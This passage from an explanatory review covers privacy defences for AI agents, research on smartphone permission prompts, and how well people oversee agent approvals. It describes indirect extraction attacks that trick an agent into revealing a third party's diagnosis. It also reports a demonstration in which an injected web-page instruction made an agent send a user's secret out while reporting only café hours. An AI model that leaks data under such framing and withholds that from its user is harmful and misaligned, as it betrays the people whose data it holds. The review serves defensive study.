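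Shim and colleagues designed it for a situation in which the attacker is simply someone who writes to the agent. In their example, Jane's agent has access to Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife, Emily, wants it. They devised three approaches that don't look like requests for information:

- Emily shares a page for joint notes on Mark's care, with a blank section for Jane to fill in.
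- Emily shares a list of true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The statements that remain must be true.
- Emily sends a message asking the agent to reply only "completed", while a separate shared page asks for the details.

The deletion trick is an implicit flow, since the agent reveals the diagnosis without writing it. Under a defence that instructed it to verify identities and obtain consent, the agent leaked at most 3.0 percent of the sensitive items against the strongest earlier attacks, but between 43.8 and 75.6 percent against the new ones. The agent didn't recognise that anyone was asking for information, so it never started the checks.

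FlowSeal performs the check outside the agent. Its software intercepts every attempt to write or share something, lets messages to trusted recipients through, and blocks those to recipients the owner has ruled out. For anyone else, a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records and labels the output "safe" or "blocked". That model never receives the conversation, so Emily's framing can't influence it directly.

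FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 percent of sensitive items across eight sets of attacks, and its agent completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks. The best of the other defences completed 75.9 percent but leaked far more under the new attacks. These results are good evidence that the agent shouldn't decide whether to run a check. FlowSeal still relies on a model to detect whether the output reveals anything, so it doesn't offer a guarantee like GAAP's. Its formal proof excludes that model's mistakes, and the study doesn't cover prompt injection.

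The separate model was necessary. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that blocked all output to unknown recipients, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks, because the owners in that test ignored every request for access. With a rule that allowed all such output, 24.9 percent of items leaked under the shared-notes attack.

Requests for consent worked less well. In a test where owners agreed to share when asked, only 32.7 percent of the authorised information reached the recipient, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 percent under the other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often, at 0.71 requests per run compared with 0.92 to 1.01 for the others. That difference seems too small to explain the whole gap. A system that protects Mark's diagnosis this well may also fail to send it to his doctor when Mark wants it to.

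### Keeping labels from one request to the next

SPA (Girrens and Wang) handles agents that store a result and use it later. Like CaMeL, it has a model write the whole plan before any tool runs. The plan's language has only six kinds of step, so software can check every possible flow in advance, including the implicit flows created by branches and loops. Each stored result keeps its original label, so an untrusted invoice stored on Monday is still untrusted on Tuesday. Later planners see only a description of the result.

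SPA assumes that the user's requests are trustworthy and that whoever set it up chose the right labels and tool policies. Attacks against it succeeded zero percent of the time on AgentDojo and 0.2 percent of the time on a version with several linked requests. But turning on the flow checks reduced task completion from 53.0 to 29.0 percent on AgentDojo, and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent on the linked version. Most of the loss came from plans that used outside data in an action requiring trusted data, as many ordinary tasks do.

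### Controlling what a database query reveals

Joined labels work poorly for statistics. A company might want to publish the average salary in each department, but the join rule would make the average as secret as the individual salaries behind it. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose rules about how a query combines the data. One example rule drops any row of a public result that draws on fewer than three people. An agent could then report the average for a department of 50 but not for a department of one, where the average would reveal that person's salary.

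Their system, FlowGuard, enforces such rules by rewriting each query before the database runs it, so the agent can't avoid them by wording the query differently. In an early test with one simple rule, which measured only speed, FlowGuard added almost no time to most queries. The approach assumes that an administrator has written suitable rules. FlowGuard can control which figures the agent gets from the database, but something else has to control who the agent sends them to.

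### Recording disclosures instead of blocking them

Corde, from *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026), makes sure that the user can find out about a disclosure, but doesn't decide whether it is acceptable. The agent and its model run inside protected hardware that even the company operating the machines can't look into. Corde lets data leave only after recording its exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log that the user can inspect.

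In a demonstration, a user told the agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an injected instruction, and the agent sent the secret to an outside address. It told the user only the opening hours. Corde didn't prevent the leak, but the log contained the outgoing request, including the secret.

Recording disclosures made tasks take only about 0.5 percent longer. The guarantee depends on the hardware, and on the user or an auditor checking which software runs inside it. Shiina and colleagues also assume that the provider won't do anything that might later be traced, such as hiding secrets in code inside an innocent-looking message. A log helps the user little when the disclosed data can't be replaced, such as a home address, although a company may be less likely to collect data it shouldn't have if it could be found out.

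### Which lost tasks could a better model recover?

All these tests used models well behind those of late 2026, and some of the failures were ordinary model mistakes. Fides sometimes failed with GPT-4o because the model confused the names of its variables. Fides's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 percent with OpenAI's o1. Current models should make fewer such mistakes and be better at writing a working program on the first attempt, which would help CaMeL and GAAP.

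Other failures come from the rules themselves. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right steps depend on what the agent reads during the task. The steps depend on it in only 5 percent of office tasks, but in 43.8 percent of banking tasks and 42.9 percent of Slack tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Fides deliberately blocks the resulting payment because the file might come from an attacker.

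A more capable model can't avoid this by planning better. Paying a bill means sending money to an account number that somebody else supplied, so someone has to vouch for the number before the agent can use it. Disclosure is a little easier because the user often knows in advance that the airline can be given the passport number, and has to tell GAAP only once.

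## What did smartphone permissions teach?

Each GAAP prompt covers one data item and one recipient, and GAAP saves the answer for reuse. Phones have saved people's answers for years too, but each answer usually covers an app and a type of data, such as a weather app and the phone's location. It doesn't cover where the app then sends the location. Researchers have measured how many people read phone permissions, what they would refuse if they could, and where apps send the data.

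### Lists shown before installation

Up to version 5.1, Android listed an app's permissions once, before installation, and the user had to accept all of them or not install the app. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. Each entry on the list had a large category heading, such as "Network communication", and a smaller label, such as "Full Internet access". Tapping the entry opened a longer explanation.

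In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether people used these lists. They surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, and interviewed 25 others in a coffee shop. They asked each interviewee to install a coupon app on their own phone and talk through what they were doing. The researchers didn't mention permissions or say that they studied security. After the interviewee had passed the page with the list, the researchers asked what had been on it.

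Of the 24 people who had previously installed apps on their own, four looked at the permissions. Ten didn't look but knew the list was there, and ten didn't know it existed. In the survey, 17.5 percent of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. The first sample is small and the survey relies on people's memories, but the two results agree closely. Three of the people who knew about the list said they used to read it and had stopped. About 90 percent of apps showed a permission warning, so people had plenty of chances to get used to the warnings.

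Reading the list didn't help much either. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only eight of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Just over half of the answers included at least one correct option. The category headings caused many of the mistakes. Android listed the permission to dial phone numbers under "Services that cost you money", and respondents were almost as likely to think it let an app charge their credit card as to think it let the app make calls.

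People also found it hard to work out what an app couldn't do. When the researchers asked whether a familiar app could send text messages without the user's knowledge, nine of 25 people answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. To rule this out, they needed to know that Android had a separate permission for sending texts and that the app didn't have it. Similarly, a user who lets an agent "use email" can't tell from that phrase whether the agent may forward attachments.

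People did somewhat better on internet access, the permission most relevant to disclosure. In the survey, 41 percent of those asked knew that "Full Internet access" let an app send information to its own server. In the interviews, where people explained the permissions of an app they used, 68 percent described this one correctly. Many users therefore understood that data could leave the phone, but the permission list didn't show which data would leave or who would get it.

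### Where the data went

An app with permission to read the phone's location and permission to use the internet could send the location to anyone. Users had accepted both permissions, but nobody had asked them about the combination. Since version 6, Android has prompted users only for permissions it classes as dangerous. Internet access isn't one of them, so users get no prompt about an app's ability to send data over the internet.

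*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) examined what apps did with this freedom by adding labels to data in Android, a technique called taint tracking. Apps get the phone's location through a single Android service, so TaintDroid adds a "location" label there. The software that runs an app's code copies the label whenever the app copies the data or calculates something from it. The label also stays with data that an app saves to a file or sends to another app. When labelled data reaches the network, TaintDroid records the type of data, the app that sent it and its destination.

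The researchers picked 30 popular apps that could use the internet and also the location, camera or microphone. They tested the apps by hand for a little over 100 minutes in total. TaintDroid flagged 105 connections that contained private data. The researchers judged 37 clearly legitimate, such as one that sent a location to download a map of the area. They classed the other 68, from 20 of the apps, as potential misuse.

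Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising companies, sometimes when no advertisement was on the screen. Only two of them showed a licence agreement at first use, and neither mentioned the practice. Another app sent the phone number and SIM card identifiers to its developer right after installation, before the user opened it. A later version of *TaintDroid* reports that a similar share of apps potentially misused data in a 2012 test.

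"Potential misuse" was the researchers' own judgement, and they couldn't see what the companies did with the data. But the study shows that users could learn little from the permission list. Three other apps sent the location only when the user requested local content, and their location and internet permissions would have looked the same on the installation page as those of the apps that sent it to advertisers.

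TaintDroid could do all this with little delay because an app is an ordinary program whose variables the phone's software can track. It still misses implicit flows, as Denning's analysis would predict, so a developer could deliberately avoid detection. It can also label too much data, because it keeps only one label for each file.

### Blocking the data or faking it

*These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For* (Hornyack, Han and colleagues, 2011) presents AppFence, which uses TaintDroid's labels to stop unwanted disclosures. The researchers first extended the tracking to more kinds of data and used 110 apps for about five minutes each. They chose apps that requested many permissions.

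| Data | Apps that requested access | Apps that sent it anywhere | Apps that sent it to advertising or analytics companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 73 | 45 | 30 |
| Device identifier | 83 | 31 | 14 |
| Contacts | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| Text messages | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Five minutes isn't long enough to catch everything an app might send, but access was still a poor guide to disclosure. Most apps that could read the location sent it, while most apps that could read contacts didn't send them. One that did, an app for looking up unknown callers, uploaded users' contacts before asking whether it could. A messaging app uploaded every phone number in the user's address book without notice. In both cases, the people listed in the address books never saw a permission list.

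AppFence can protect each kind of data in two ways. It can give the app fake data, such as an empty contact list, a fixed location, or a different device identifier for each app. Or it can let the app use the real data on the phone and block any message that contains it. The block can apply to every destination or only to known advertising and analytics companies.

Hornyack and colleagues tested these controls on 50 of the apps. They used scripts to repeat the same taps with and without the controls, and compared the screens.

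| Control | Apps with no visible change | Apps that lost only their ads | Apps that lost a feature or stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake data | 56% | 0% | 44% |
| Block private data to every destination | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| Block private data to advertising and analytics companies | 90% | 8% | 2% |

The last row is the most encouraging for a permission system that considers recipients. Most apps could work normally without sending private data to advertisers, but nearly half of them needed to send it to somebody. But a list of companies is easy to get around, because an app can send the data to its developer's server, which passes it on.

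Fake data worked better for information the user never sees, such as the device identifier. Blocking worked better for contacts, which the user wants to see in the app. With the better control for each app, 66 percent of apps ran without side effects. The other 34 percent had features that required the disclosure, such as searching for nearby shops or finding friends who use the same app. No technical control could remove the conflict between those features and privacy, so somebody had to decide whether each feature was worth the disclosure.

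Agents often do work like that of the last group. For example, an agent can't check a passenger in for a flight by giving the airline a fake passport number. Substitution is more useful when it happens between the user's data and the model, as with GAAP's private-data store.

### Getting around a refusal

A permission system can also fail after the user refuses. In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (2019), Reardon, Feal and colleagues ran hundreds of thousands of Android apps on instrumented phones and watched for apps sending data they had no permission to read. They then reverse-engineered those apps to find out how they had obtained the data.

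Hundreds of popular apps and third-party software kits bypassed the permission system to get a phone's location or identifiers unique to it. Some used side channels, which are gaps in the permission system that expose protected information by another route. Others used covert channels, in which an app with permission passes the data to one without. Researchers reported the problems to Google, which paid them a reward.

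The researchers found these leaks by examining what left the phone rather than what each app was allowed to read. The same approach would help with agents, since private information is often stored in several places. Suppose a user refuses to let the check-in agent open their passport scan. The agent may still find the passport number in an old booking email, without trying to get around the refusal. A rule protecting the scan wouldn't apply, but a rule against sending the passport number would, if the software recognises the number.

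### Asking on first use

Early on, Apple's iOS asked for location access when an app requested it, so the prompt appeared in the context of what the user was doing, whereas Android asked for permissions at installation. Android's developers had resisted prompts like Apple's because they expected people to start pressing "OK" on everything. But Felt and colleagues found that people dismissed the installation page in much the same way, and noted that it lacked any context. Android 6 switched to prompting the user the first time an app requests a sensitive type of data, and it applies the answer to that app's later requests for the same type.

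This assumes that people would give the same answer later. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues tested that assumption in *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015). They gave 36 people phones that recorded every request for protected data and took screenshots during some of the sensitive ones. The participants used these as their main phones for a week. The researchers then showed each participant some of their own screenshots, explained what the app had accessed and asked whether they would have prevented it.

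The 36 participants would have blocked 35 percent of 423 requests, and 30 of them would have blocked at least one. In just over half of the cases they wanted to block, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. In about a third, they considered the data too private whether the app needed it or not. Most of the requests they would have allowed were for data they thought the app needed, such as a weather app's request for their location.

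Their answers also depended on whether they could tell that the app was running. They would have blocked 29 percent of requests from apps that were visible or gave some other sign, such as playing music, and 43 percent of requests from apps hidden in the background. Three quarters of all requests on the phones came from hidden apps. Android showed an icon when an app used the GPS receiver, but apps had other ways to find the location, and the icon appeared for only 0.04 percent of location requests.

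When the researchers asked the same person twice about the same app and type of data, the two answers matched only 51 percent of the time. They matched 84 percent of the time when the app was also equally visible in both cases. The researchers therefore suggested asking once for each combination of app, data type and visibility. Each person would have seen about 29 prompts in the first week while using the phone, and presumably far fewer afterwards. Asking every time wasn't possible, because apps made the most sensitive kinds of request about every 20 seconds.

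These results are better evidence of what surprised participants than of what they would refuse in practice. Participants were answering about past requests, and saying they would have blocked one had no consequences for them. Someone who says they would have blocked a map app's access to their location might change their mind once the map stops working. Some participants may also have been wrong about what an app needed.

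### Predicting the next answer

First-use prompts scored better in a larger study by the same group, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), which followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked participants whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. They wanted to deny 60 percent of these requests, although the wording made clear that their answer wouldn't change anything.

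The researchers then calculated how often each policy would have matched a person's answers. Asking on first use matched them 84.6 percent of the time for the median participant. The old installation lists, which in effect allow every later request, matched them 25 percent of the time.

The average across users combines two very different groups. About half the participants, whom the researchers called "Defaulters", denied either less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of requests. A system that saves a Defaulter's first answer will predict their later answers well. The other participants, called "Contextuals", varied their answers with the situation, and a saved answer was wrong for them about a third of the time.

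The researchers also trained a classifier, a statistical model that predicts whether a person would allow or deny a request. Its predictions are based at first on other people's answers, and then also on the new user's answers to their first few prompts. Its inputs include the type of data, the time of day, whether the requesting app is visible, and how often the user has denied similar requests. If the prediction is uncertain, the phone can prompt the user.

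| Policy | Contextuals | Defaulters | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything after installation | 44.1% | 6.0% | 25.0% |
| Ask on first use | 64.5% | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| Classifier, after 12 prompts | About 80% | Close to 100% | 96.8% |

Many users would find the classifier less accurate than its overall figure of 96.8 percent suggests. For Contextuals, it made 43 percent fewer errors than asking on first use, but it still got about one decision in five wrong. These users think about each request, so they are the most likely to care about errors. For ten participants, the classifier's confidence in some decisions remained low even after 12 prompts, and its median accuracy for them was only 60 percent.

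Adding visibility to the first-use rule didn't improve it in this study, although it made a large difference in the earlier one. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study counted repeated answers across a small group and this one took the median person's accuracy. Visibility still affected what Contextuals chose, so it may work better as one clue among several than as a fixed part of the rule.

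Another weakness of first-use prompts is that a user's answer to a harmless request can also apply to a later, sensitive one. An app may first use its location permission to check whether the phone has a GPS receiver, and Android then applies the user's answer when the app reads the actual location. In the group's earlier data, 79 percent of first requests revealed nothing sensitive. Claude Code's saved approvals for web domains can have the same problem.

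### Letting the user's own action grant permission

In 2012, Roesner and colleagues proposed user-driven access control, a way to avoid most permission prompts. A person who presses a camera button already shows that they want to take a picture, so the phone can treat the press as permission to use the camera instead of showing a separate prompt.

For this to be safe, the phone's operating system has to control the button. It supplies the button, which the researchers called an access control gadget, and the app only chooses where to put it. When the user presses the button, the operating system takes the picture and gives it to the app. The app can't fake a press, and it can't use the camera at other times.

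In their 2017 study, Wijesekera and colleagues raise two objections to requiring a user action for each data access. Apps access data far too often for that, and many legitimate requests happen when the user isn't interacting with the phone. A navigation app, for example, has to keep reading the location while the driver watches the road.

Both objections are stronger for agents, because people use agents to avoid pressing the buttons themselves. But some user actions still show what the user wants. A traveller who attaches a passport scan to a check-in request chooses the document and the task in one step, and gives the agent less access than if they shared a whole folder. Similarly, a user could identify the recipient of a boarding pass by choosing a friend's name from their address book, in a window the agent can't control.

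The camera button controls whether the app gets the picture, but not where the app can send it afterwards. A similar control for disclosure would need a user action that selects both the data and the recipient, as when someone chooses a photo and then taps a contact to share it with.

### Apple's rule about tracking

App Tracking Transparency, which Apple introduced with iOS 14.5 in April 2021, deals more directly with sharing. An app has to ask before it tracks someone across other companies' apps and websites, even if it would use data it already has. For example, a shopping app may have a good reason to hold a customer's email address, but it needs permission to give the address to an advertising network that will use it to target the customer elsewhere.

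Estimates of how many people agree to tracking vary widely, partly because some count all users and others count only those who saw the prompt. If a user refuses, iOS itself blocks access to the phone's advertising identifier by giving the app a row of zeros instead. But the ban on tracking by other means depends on developers following Apple's policy and on Apple catching those who don't.

*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. The rule kept apps from collecting the advertising identifier without permission, because Apple's software controlled access to it. The rule worked much less well where it relied on developers to comply. The apps contained about as many tracking libraries as before, and many still collected details about the device that could help identify it. Some worked with a server to compute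 a replacement identifier from such details, although Apple's policy forbids this.

In November 2025, Apple added AI services to its App Store rules. An app must now disclose clearly where it will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get explicit permission first. For an agent on an iPhone, the obvious recipient is the company that runs the model, if that isn't the app's own developer. One prompt could get permanent permission to share data with that company, but the user wouldn't learn from it which airlines, shops or strangers the agent will write to later.

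### What is different about agents

Permissions are easier to manage for phone apps than for agents, partly because the phone's operating system can identify the kind of data an app is requesting. Location comes from the location service and contacts come from the address book. In their studies, Wijesekera and colleagues needed only about a dozen permissions to cover the data they considered most sensitive. An agent that opens an inbox may find a passport number, a diagnosis and a complaint about a colleague in the same email thread, and the email service doesn't label them separately.

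Agents also keep encountering new recipients. On a phone, first-use prompts become rare once the user has installed their usual apps. But a user might ask an agent to get quotes from five plumbers, each of whom needs an address, a phone number and a photo of the leak. That makes 15 combinations of data and recipient, and the user may never have answered a question about any of them. Saved answers help little with one-off jobs like this, because next month's job may involve five roofers instead.

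Android's installation page shows the risk of solving this with one broad approval. It bundled together everything an app might ever do, before the user knew which parts would matter. A single approval for the plumbers could be much more specific, because by then the agent knows the task, the three items and perhaps all five companies. An approval that covers many items needn't be a problem if they all belong to the same job and the user can see who will get them.

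Participants in the 2015 study most often objected to permission requests because the data seemed irrelevant to what the app was doing. Phone software can only infer what the user is trying to do from the app on the screen, but an agent's software has the user's own request. A check can compare the data with that request and flag the passport number as irrelevant to finding a plumber.

The finding about hidden apps is harder to apply to agents. People were more willing to block apps that worked out of sight, but they expect an agent to keep working while they do something else, so a background step isn't suspicious in itself. However, the user won't notice an unexpected disclosure as it happens in the background, so a rule that depends on them watching is unlikely to help.

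Phone users could also rely on each other. Most people in the 2012 study didn't understand permissions well, but about a fifth of those interviewed were aware of them and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues suggested that they could warn everyone else through app reviews, and six of the 25 interviewees had already learned about permissions from reviews or news reports. This works because an app requests the same permissions from all its users. Other people can warn that an agent tends to overshare, but they can't review the particular email it is about to send to someone's landlord.

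## Do people catch bad requests when asked?

Nobody else can check that email before the agent sends it, so the user has to decide. Several of the systems above depend on the user making such decisions correctly. Prudentia's designers assumed in their tests that people would approve harmless calls and stop malicious ones, and GAAP protects a passport number only if the user refuses to send it to the wrong recipient. Research on older security warnings gives some reason to doubt that people will do this reliably. Since 2024, a few studies have also tested people who oversee agents.

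### Habit

People can get used to accepting a dialog without reading it. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports an experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a typical consent dialog. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary both made people less likely to consent. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more often people accepted it blindly, presumably because they had already clicked through so many of those agreements.

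Habituation is the weakening of a response to something a person sees repeatedly. Brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, showed a sharp drop in visual processing the second time people saw a security warning. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. The average number of places their eyes rested on an image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

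People in a scanner risk nothing by ignoring a warning, so the same team also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday, the students chose three apps from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before starting. They also believed that the store had no connection to the researchers and that the apps might be dangerous.

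The students saw fewer than five permission lists a day on average. At the start, they rejected 87 percent of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students whose lists always looked the same rejected only 55 percent, while those whose lists kept changing in appearance still rejected 76 percent. The students knew what to look for, so poor understanding can't explain the decline. At least part of the difference between the groups probably came from attention. Students might also have decided that the apps were safe after installing a few without trouble, but that should have affected both groups.

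### Why people heed some warnings

Field data from web browsers are more encouraging. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users during normal browsing. Malware warnings appeared when a site might infect the computer, and phishing warnings appeared when it might trick the visitor into giving up information. SSL warnings appeared when the browser couldn't verify a site's identity. The table shows how often people continued past each type of warning.

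| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people heeded the warning. False alarms probably explain much of the difference between the types. The list of dangerous sites behind the malware and phishing warnings had very few mistakes, so anyone who saw one of these warnings had good reason to leave. An SSL warning could mean an attacker was intercepting the connection, but it often meant only that the site's owner had misconfigured something, and the browser usually couldn't distinguish the two.

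Chrome users may also have paid less attention to warnings because they saw them repeatedly. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site despite an SSL error, while Chrome warned again on every visit. But part of the gap between the browsers comes from counting each repeated warning. Someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times has ignored one warning out of two in Firefox, but nine out of ten in Chrome. Chrome also refused to let users past SSL errors on some important sites, such as PayPal, so the warnings they could ignore were more often for less important sites.

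People also responded to information in the main text of a warning. Chrome's SSL warning named the specific problem there, and users ignored 81.8 percent of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but only 57.4 percent of those about an expired certificate. Untrusted issuers were the most common problem, and users clicked past those warnings fastest. Firefox left the details for a later dialog, where the type of error made little difference to what users did. Chrome users rarely looked for more information, clicking the "Help me understand" link on 1.6 percent of SSL warnings.

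Extra clicks didn't seem to help. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware warning and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users got past it more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning and then click as many times as they need to.

Technical skill may not help either. Linux users, who the researchers assumed were more skilled on average, ignored 18.2 percent of Firefox's malware warnings, compared with 7.1 percent for Windows users. In Chrome, Linux users ignored malware warnings less often than Windows users did, so the evidence is weak, but it gives no reason to assume that programmers will be especially careful with an agent's prompts.

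An agent's permission prompts are more like the SSL warnings than the malware warnings, because they are frequent and mostly concern harmless steps. They are also usually worded as neutral questions, whereas the browser warnings were worded as advice not to continue.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97 percent. The company sees such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

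But careful people would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe. Let b be the share of requests that a user should refuse, c the share of those bad requests that they do refuse, and f the share of good requests that they refuse anyway, perhaps because they would rather do the step differently. The overall refusal rate is

r = bc + (1 − b)f

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is bad and that users refuse 3 percent of the good ones. A user who catches every bad request will refuse 3.1 percent of all requests, compared with 3.0 percent for a user who catches none. Both round to an approval rate of 97 percent, so that rate is almost no evidence about c, the number that matters for safety. The rise from 93 percent is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have started making better requests.

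Users do push back when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole job before starting. They reject 39 percent of these plans, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But a user can reject a plan because they want a different design, and a plan contains many more things to disagree with than a single command, so the 39 percent figure doesn't measure how often users would catch a dangerous plan.

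Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, so users in those sessions had no requests to judge.

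*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often review works.

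In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described similar habits. One participant clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes bypassed them outright. But participants were more willing to approve an action that matched what they had asked for, and several wanted the agent to stay within a particular file or folder. This resembles what phone users told researchers about apps. People can have sensible views about what an agent should do without applying them to every prompt.

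Users may also supervise by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often. A user who interrupts an agent while it is editing the wrong file can restore the old version. Interrupting works badly for disclosure because the recipient may have the data before the user notices.

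### The test with planted commands

To find out how many bad requests people catch, researchers have to know which requests are bad. Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

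The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The reviewer blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that it allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have caught 89.6 percent, barely more than the reviewer alone.

Testers also refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different testers. Those who reached 50 prompts may have worked faster or approved more readily from the start. The app-store experiment is better evidence that repetition itself causes fatigue, because it followed the same students for three weeks.

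Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the failures, though. Even early on, testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Showing fewer prompts might keep the approval rate near that level, but it would still be high. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work with agents or other software. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

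That last possibility is a serious limitation, since the testers weren't protecting their own files or employer. Earlier research on browser warnings had the same problem. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues in which 53 percent of participants clicked past a warning on a bank's website. Only 36 percent of those using their own login details did. More than 40 percent of participants in a later study said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue. Developers working on their own projects may therefore catch more than 13.6 percent, though they would have to do several times better to match the automatic reviewer.

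The test also didn't measure how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic measured such mistakes separately on its employees' ordinary work and found few. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic compared the reviewer with typical users, and someone who reads each command carefully might do better.

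Anthropic also studied real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions with the automatic reviewer. Unlike the paid testers, these users had their own work at stake. But they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, and ordinary sessions presumably contain far less harm.

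None of these results is specifically about disclosure. The planted commands covered dangerous actions in general, and Anthropic doesn't report separate results for commands that would have sent data out. A developer can recognise some destructive commands from their text alone. To judge a disclosure, they also have to know what a file contains and who will receive it, which the command may not show.

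### Overseeing what an agent writes

The most direct evidence on disclosure comes from *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), which gave each of 300 people one of six situations, such as answering a mother's question about work or posting on Facebook about an upcoming trip. Participants first read the relevant messages and notes and wrote their own reply. Then, before anyone had mentioned privacy to them, they saw an agent's reply and chose which of the two they preferred, or answered that both were good.

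The researchers picked cases in which the agent's reply disclosed every sensitive item in the material. In one, a reply to a friend looking for a job included another candidate's traumatic experience. To measure the leaks by each participant's own standards, the researchers waited until participants had chosen, then listed the sensitive items, with the recipient and the people affected, and asked how harmful it would be to disclose each one.

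On average, participants' own drafts disclosed 15.7 percent of the items they later rated as harmful. The replies they chose disclosed 38.4 percent if the answer "both are good" counts as choosing their own draft, and 55.0 percent if it counts as approving the agent's. Zhang and colleagues prefer the second figure because an agent would normally send its own reply unless the user objected. By either count, people approved disclosures they would mostly have avoided in their own drafts.

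Only 28.3 percent of participants both chose their own draft and gave privacy as a reason. Another 12.7 percent chose their own draft mainly because it sounded like them, and later recognised the harm. They might have chosen the draft that leaked information if it had imitated their style better.

A further 21.3 percent accepted the agent's reply and recognised the harm only when the researchers pointed it out. More than half of this group had liked the reply for its detail. When an agent overshares, the details it should have left out can make the message look helpful, so a user who checks only whether the message is good may approve it because of those details.

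Some participants saw no harm even after reading the list. Their approval may have reflected their real preferences, but that doesn't settle whether the disclosure was acceptable to the people it was about. Participants tended to rate other people's information, or information from work, as less harmful to post on social media than their own. One participant playing a therapist wrote a Facebook post that named the patient and exaggerated how long the patient had been sober, so the leak would have come from the user even if the agent had been careful.

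The agents' replies came from outdated models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers chose replies that leaked information, so the percentages don't predict how much today's agents would disclose. They are more useful as evidence about reviewers, who will face the same difficulty whenever an agent's message is well written but discloses too much. Real users might do worse than these participants, because most won't write their own version first. In the study, 63.7 percent of participants wanted to review an agent's reply before it was sent.

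*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites with dark patterns, designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Each participant did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on eight others by watching a recording they could pause or skip. People generally fell for fewer dark patterns when overseeing the agent, but their attention narrowed to whatever it was doing. The researchers had picked Operator because it avoided the most dark patterns in their earlier tests, so much of the improvement may have come from the agent rather than the person watching it.

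### When the prompt names the disclosure

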